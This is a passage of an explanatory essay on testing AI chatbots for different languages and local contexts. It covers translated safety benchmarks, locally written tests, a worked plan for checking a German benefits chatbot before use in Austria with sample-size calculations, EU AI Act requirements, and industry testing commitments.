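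Trhlik and colleagues also repeated an experiment by Mazeika and colleagues that estimates how a model trades one outcome against another, such as money against lives. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across the five framings was 2.47 times the lowest, but the broad ranking of outcomes hardly changed.

Some of this variation may be appropriate, since a school essay and a Reddit post have different readers. The study can't separate a change in the model's preferences from a change in its prediction of what readers expect. That distinction hardly matters to an organisation choosing a chatbot, because its users get the changed answer either way. Trhlik and colleagues advise evaluators to limit their conclusions to the framings they tested or to study how results vary between framings. Their study was in English, and none of its framings involved advising a member of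 the public.

### T. S. Eliot in Canada

Translating an existing test is a cheap way to extend it to another country. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports on a joint trial of this approach by AI safety institutes and other official bodies from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The participants tested two older open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu.

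The prompts covered violent crime, non-violent crime, privacy, intellectual property and jailbreaks. People and software translated more than 6,000 of them, and native speakers checked the translations. Human annotators then judged whether each answer was relevant and avoided enabling harm.

On average, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. Results in other languages tended to be slightly worse than in English. Both models were weakest against jailbreaks, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one of them gave acceptable answers only about half the time. But on privacy, English did worse than other languages, trailing the best language by about 8 points for one model and 14 for the other. Most languages had few annotators and the results come from a single run, so small differences between languages mean little.

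In one testing exercise, a Canadian team translated prompts into Hong Kong Cantonese but judged the answers by the law and culture that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt tested whether a model would help someone infringe the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. Copyright in Eliot's work expired in Canada at the start of 2016, but in Britain it lasts until the end of 2035. A refusal that is correct in Britain is therefore unnecessary in Canada, and even a perfect translation of the prompt would not reveal this.

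Translated questions may also be ones that local people would never ask. A prompt in Telugu, a language of southern India, asked whether a man living in Yokohama was somebody's biological parent. Few Telugu speakers are likely to need this information. The model answered with nonsense, switched into English and ended up discussing the birthplace of the actress Reese Witherspoon.

A third model also judged the answers, which would make such tests much cheaper if it were reliable. It disagreed with the human annotators on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. Most often, it had accepted an answer that began with a warning but then gave harmful information. In Cantonese, the disagreement was no more than 5%. The Canadian team still found that the judge model did not account for the regional context, so a low rate of disagreement is not enough to show that a model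 can assess answers for local conditions.

*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a later joint exercise that tested AI agents for fraud, cybersecurity threats and leaks of sensitive information. This time the participants used two judge models and translated the instructions as well as the tasks. However, they again started with English tests and translated them into eight languages.

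### Tests written by local people

Local test writers can include questions that no English test contains. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of tuberculosis, which is common in India but much rarer in parts of the West. A health test translated from English may not cover what Indian patients want to know about the disease's symptoms and treatment. Likewise, a test of reproductive health advice in Tagalog should not only use good Tagalog but also reflect the social barriers that people in the Philippines face.

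Microsoft and the Collective Intelligence Project took this approach with Samiksha, a set of tests for India. They developed it with community health workers, who know how people look for health information and what stops them from getting it. The health workers contributed the terms people use and the length of answer they prefer. A developer translating an English test could easily have got both wrong. Tests like this are still rare. Bhatia and colleagues cite a Microsoft Research survey that found many languages with millions of speakers appear in only one benchmark.

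Local people can also look for failures that nobody has thought to put in a test. Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* reports that in November and December 2024, a Singapore government agency and the organisation Humane Intelligence ran a red-teaming challenge, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave. According to the Frontier Model Forum, more than 350 participants from nine Asian countries looked for stereotypes in regional languages and elicited over 1,000. These give test writers a list of local prejudices to check for, but they don't show how often ordinary users would see stereotypes, because the participants were trying to elicit them.

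Another option is to use tests written for people. *Testing Low-Resource Language Support in LLMs Using Language Proficiency Exams* (2025) uses Luxembourgish exams from beginner to proficient level. These avoid the problems of translation, but they test command of the language, and a model could pass them and still give wrong answers about where people in Luxembourg apply for child benefit.

### A benefits chatbot moves to Austria

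Suppose a company has built a chatbot that answers questions about family benefits in Germany, and a regional office in Austria wants to use it. A typical question in German does not reveal which country the parent lives in, but the right answer often depends on it. German parents apply for child benefit at an office called the Familienkasse, while Austrian parents deal with the tax office. The Austrian office could test the chatbot in seven steps:

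1. Describe the setting and the people whom errors could harm.
2. Collect a random sample of real questions.
3. Have local people write more questions and judge the answers.
4. Change one fact about the context at a time, and check that the answer changes only when it should.
5. Report the results for each group separately.
6. Run a silent trial, followed by a limited one.
7. Test again after political or legal changes.

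The office begins with Groh's questions. The users are parents in one Austrian region who want to know what they can claim and how. The most harmful error is telling parents that they don't qualify when they do, because they may never apply and the office may never find out. Parents who ask in Turkish are at particular risk, since the company has tested the chatbot only in German.

The office then draws 600 questions at random from the past year's calls and emails and removes the names. It should not rely on the questions its staff remember, because those are probably unusual. In the HateDay study, classifiers that did well on ready-made tests did very badly on a random sample of ordinary tweets. The records leave out parents who never got in touch, so the office asks a local advice centre to write questions those parents might have.

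Two caseworkers and an adviser from outside the office judge each of the chatbot's answers separately, using the Austrian rules in force. They also judge some of the caseworkers' own past answers, without being told which answers came from the chatbot. Without this comparison, the office could reject a chatbot that makes fewer mistakes than its staff. For questions about a parent's circumstances, the judges also need the relevant facts about that parent.

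In the fourth step, the office writes pairs of questions that differ in one fact. If a parent in Munich and a parent in Graz ask where to apply, the answers should differ, much as in the paired questions used to test the MAPLE models. Two parents in Graz should get the same advice if the only difference is that one has a German surname and the other a Turkish one. The office needs both kinds of pair because a chatbot that gives everyone the same answer would pass the surname test, and one that changes its answer with every detail would pass the city test. Asking each question several times shows how much the answers vary at random, which was also a problem in the survey tests of models' values.

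### How many questions are enough?

Suppose the judges find 60 wrong answers out of 600, an error rate of 10%. The usual 95% margin of error is

margin = 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the error rate and n the number of questions. Here it comes to 2.4 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between about 8% and 12%.

Only 30 of the 600 questions were in Turkish, and the chatbot got 6 of them wrong. The formula is rough for so few questions, but it shows the problem:

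| Sample | Questions | Wrong answers | Error rate (%) | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 600 | 60 | 10 | ±2.4 |
| Turkish questions in that sample | 30 | 6 | 20 | ±14 |
| Turkish questions after collecting more | 300 | 60 | 20 | ±4.5 |

If the chatbot gets 20% of 30 Turkish questions wrong, its true error rate for Turkish speakers could be anywhere from about 6% to 34%. It might be no worse for them than for other parents, or it might fail them a third of the time. If the office collects 270 more Turkish questions and the error rate stays at 20%, the chatbot is clearly worse in Turkish. Turkish questions must still count for only 5% of the overall average, because that is their share of the questions the office receives.

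The margin of error depends on how many questions from the group the office tests, and hardly at all on the group's size. A group that makes up 5% of users therefore needs about as many test questions as one that makes up 50%.

Detecting rare but serious errors also requires a large sample. If none of the 30 Turkish answers wrongly tells a parent that they don't qualify, the true rate of such errors could still be almost 10%. If none of 300 answers does, the rate is probably below 1%.

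The whole test now has 870 questions. With three judges per answer and five minutes per judgement, that is about 220 hours of work, or six weeks for one person. A judge model could reduce the hours, but the office would first have to compare its judgements with people's, separately for German and Turkish.

### From silent trial to retesting

In a silent trial, the chatbot drafts an answer to every question that arrives over a month, but parents receive only the staff's answers. The trial reveals kinds of questions the sample missed and technical problems in the office, without exposing parents to the chatbot's errors.

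This test can't show what parents would do with the answers, so the office follows it with a limited trial at one branch, where a caseworker is available to help, and counts how many parents complete a correct application. Google's eye-screening system was accurate in Thailand, but researchers learned about the slow connections and the extra journeys for patients only by studying it in working clinics.

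An answer that passes these trials can become wrong later, for example if a new government changes which refugees qualify for child benefit. The office should therefore rerun the affected questions when new rules take effect, and the whole test when the company changes the model. It should also keep its questions private and replace some of them regularly, because a model may otherwise learn the answers in training. The Frontier Model Forum warns that this is harder to detect in multilingual tests, since a model may have been trained on the English original of a translated question.

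### Who has to test?

The company understands the chatbot best and the office knows most about local parents, so neither can test it well alone. Both also have reasons to want the chatbot to pass, because the company wants to sell it and the office wants to save staff time. Bhatia and colleagues call for independent evaluators and object to letting AI companies select their own. In Austria, an advice centre that represents parents could at least appoint some of the judges.

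The European Union's AI Act legally requires some of this testing for high-risk systems, including AI that public authorities use to assess whether people qualify for essential benefits. A chatbot that only explains the eligibility rules might not be covered, although parents could rely on it just as heavily.

Article 10(4) of the Act requires datasets for high-risk systems to take into account the particular features of the "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" of intended use, as far as the system's purpose requires. Under Article 42(1), the law presumes that a system meets this requirement if it has been trained and tested on data reflecting that setting.

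A company that trained its chatbot on German cases and tested it on Austrian ones would not get the presumption, because the training data must reflect the setting too. It could still try to show that it complies in another way. The presumption covers only the requirement about the setting, so a system with suitable data can still fail the Act's separate accuracy requirement.

Neither article specifies how many local examples a developer needs or how closely they must match the setting. Technical standards are supposed to supply these details, but they are late. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), only one had come out by the time of the update, and it concerned companies' quality management.

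The delay is one reason lawmakers postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the amending law took effect on 27 July 2026. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, including those that assess benefit claims, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

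*Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024* will also require public authorities to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they start using it. The first two steps of the Austrian test would provide much of the information for that assessment.

### What companies promised in New Delhi

Outside such laws, testing depends mostly on what companies choose to do. At India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026, a group of companies made two voluntary commitments. They agreed to publish anonymised statistics on how people use their systems, and to strengthen testing in underrepresented languages and cultural contexts, especially in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, and Indian developers such as Sarvam AI and BharatGen,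 according to The Asia Group's *The Big Picture*.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell told Nolan that having any commitments at all was a good sign, and hoped they would lead to binding international agreements. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, complained that the outcome left out many of the dangers discussed at the summit. Bhatia and colleagues welcomed the promise on languages but feared it could become a formality. They want companies to publish detailed results periodically and to tell the communities that helped with testing what has improved.

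So far there is little sign of this. The main joint publication since the summit appears to be a July 2026 document from the Frontier Model Forum, which mentions the commitments. Much of its advice is sensible, including tests by native authors, separate results for each language and separate checks of judge models in each language and culture. But it covers only weapons and hacking risks, and it contains no test results for any company's model, so it would not help a benefits office in Austria or India choose a chatbot. Some signatories may have done more testing since February, but none seems to have published results under the New Delhi commitment.

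### Nobody can test every setting

There are too many settings to test a system in all of them. The Austrian test took about 220 hours for one use in one region. Repeating it for 20 uses in each of 200 countries would take 880,000 hours, or roughly 500 years of full-time work. A large AI company could probably pay for that once, but many countries have several languages and legal systems, every new model needs testing again, and people who combine expert knowledge with a rare language are hard to find.

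One approach is to test most where errors would do the most harm. The Frontier Model Forum suggests tiers, with full testing for high-priority languages, basic testing for others and a minimum level of safety for the rest. It would set priorities partly by number of speakers, which makes sense on a limited budget but could leave small communities with the least protection. The harm from a wrong answer also depends on local conditions. Burmese would not have ranked high by number of speakers, yet poor moderation in Burmese contributed to one of Facebook's worst failures.

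Settings are also hard to rank by harm because nobody knows the error rate in a place they haven't tested. A small first test can help. With 50 questions from a local expert and an error rate of 20%, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points. That is too imprecise to compare two good chatbots, but it is enough to discover that a chatbot is wrong half the time.

The other reply is to restrict a system to the settings where it has passed its tests, which goes further than Groh's advice to state a model's limitations clearly. This works well for the benefits chatbot, which can refer anyone outside the region to another office. It is much harder for a general chatbot, because its developer can't foresee every question. A strict rule would also cut off speakers of untested languages, who may have no better source of help, and companies might find it cheaper to withdraw from poor countries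 than to test there.

A reasonable compromise is to let people use general chatbots widely, with warnings about untested languages and topics, but to require local testing before an institution relies on one for decisions about benefits, medical care or policing. The institution only has to test the chatbot for the setting it has chosen. If it can't spare 220 hours for checking, it should probably keep answering parents' questions itself.
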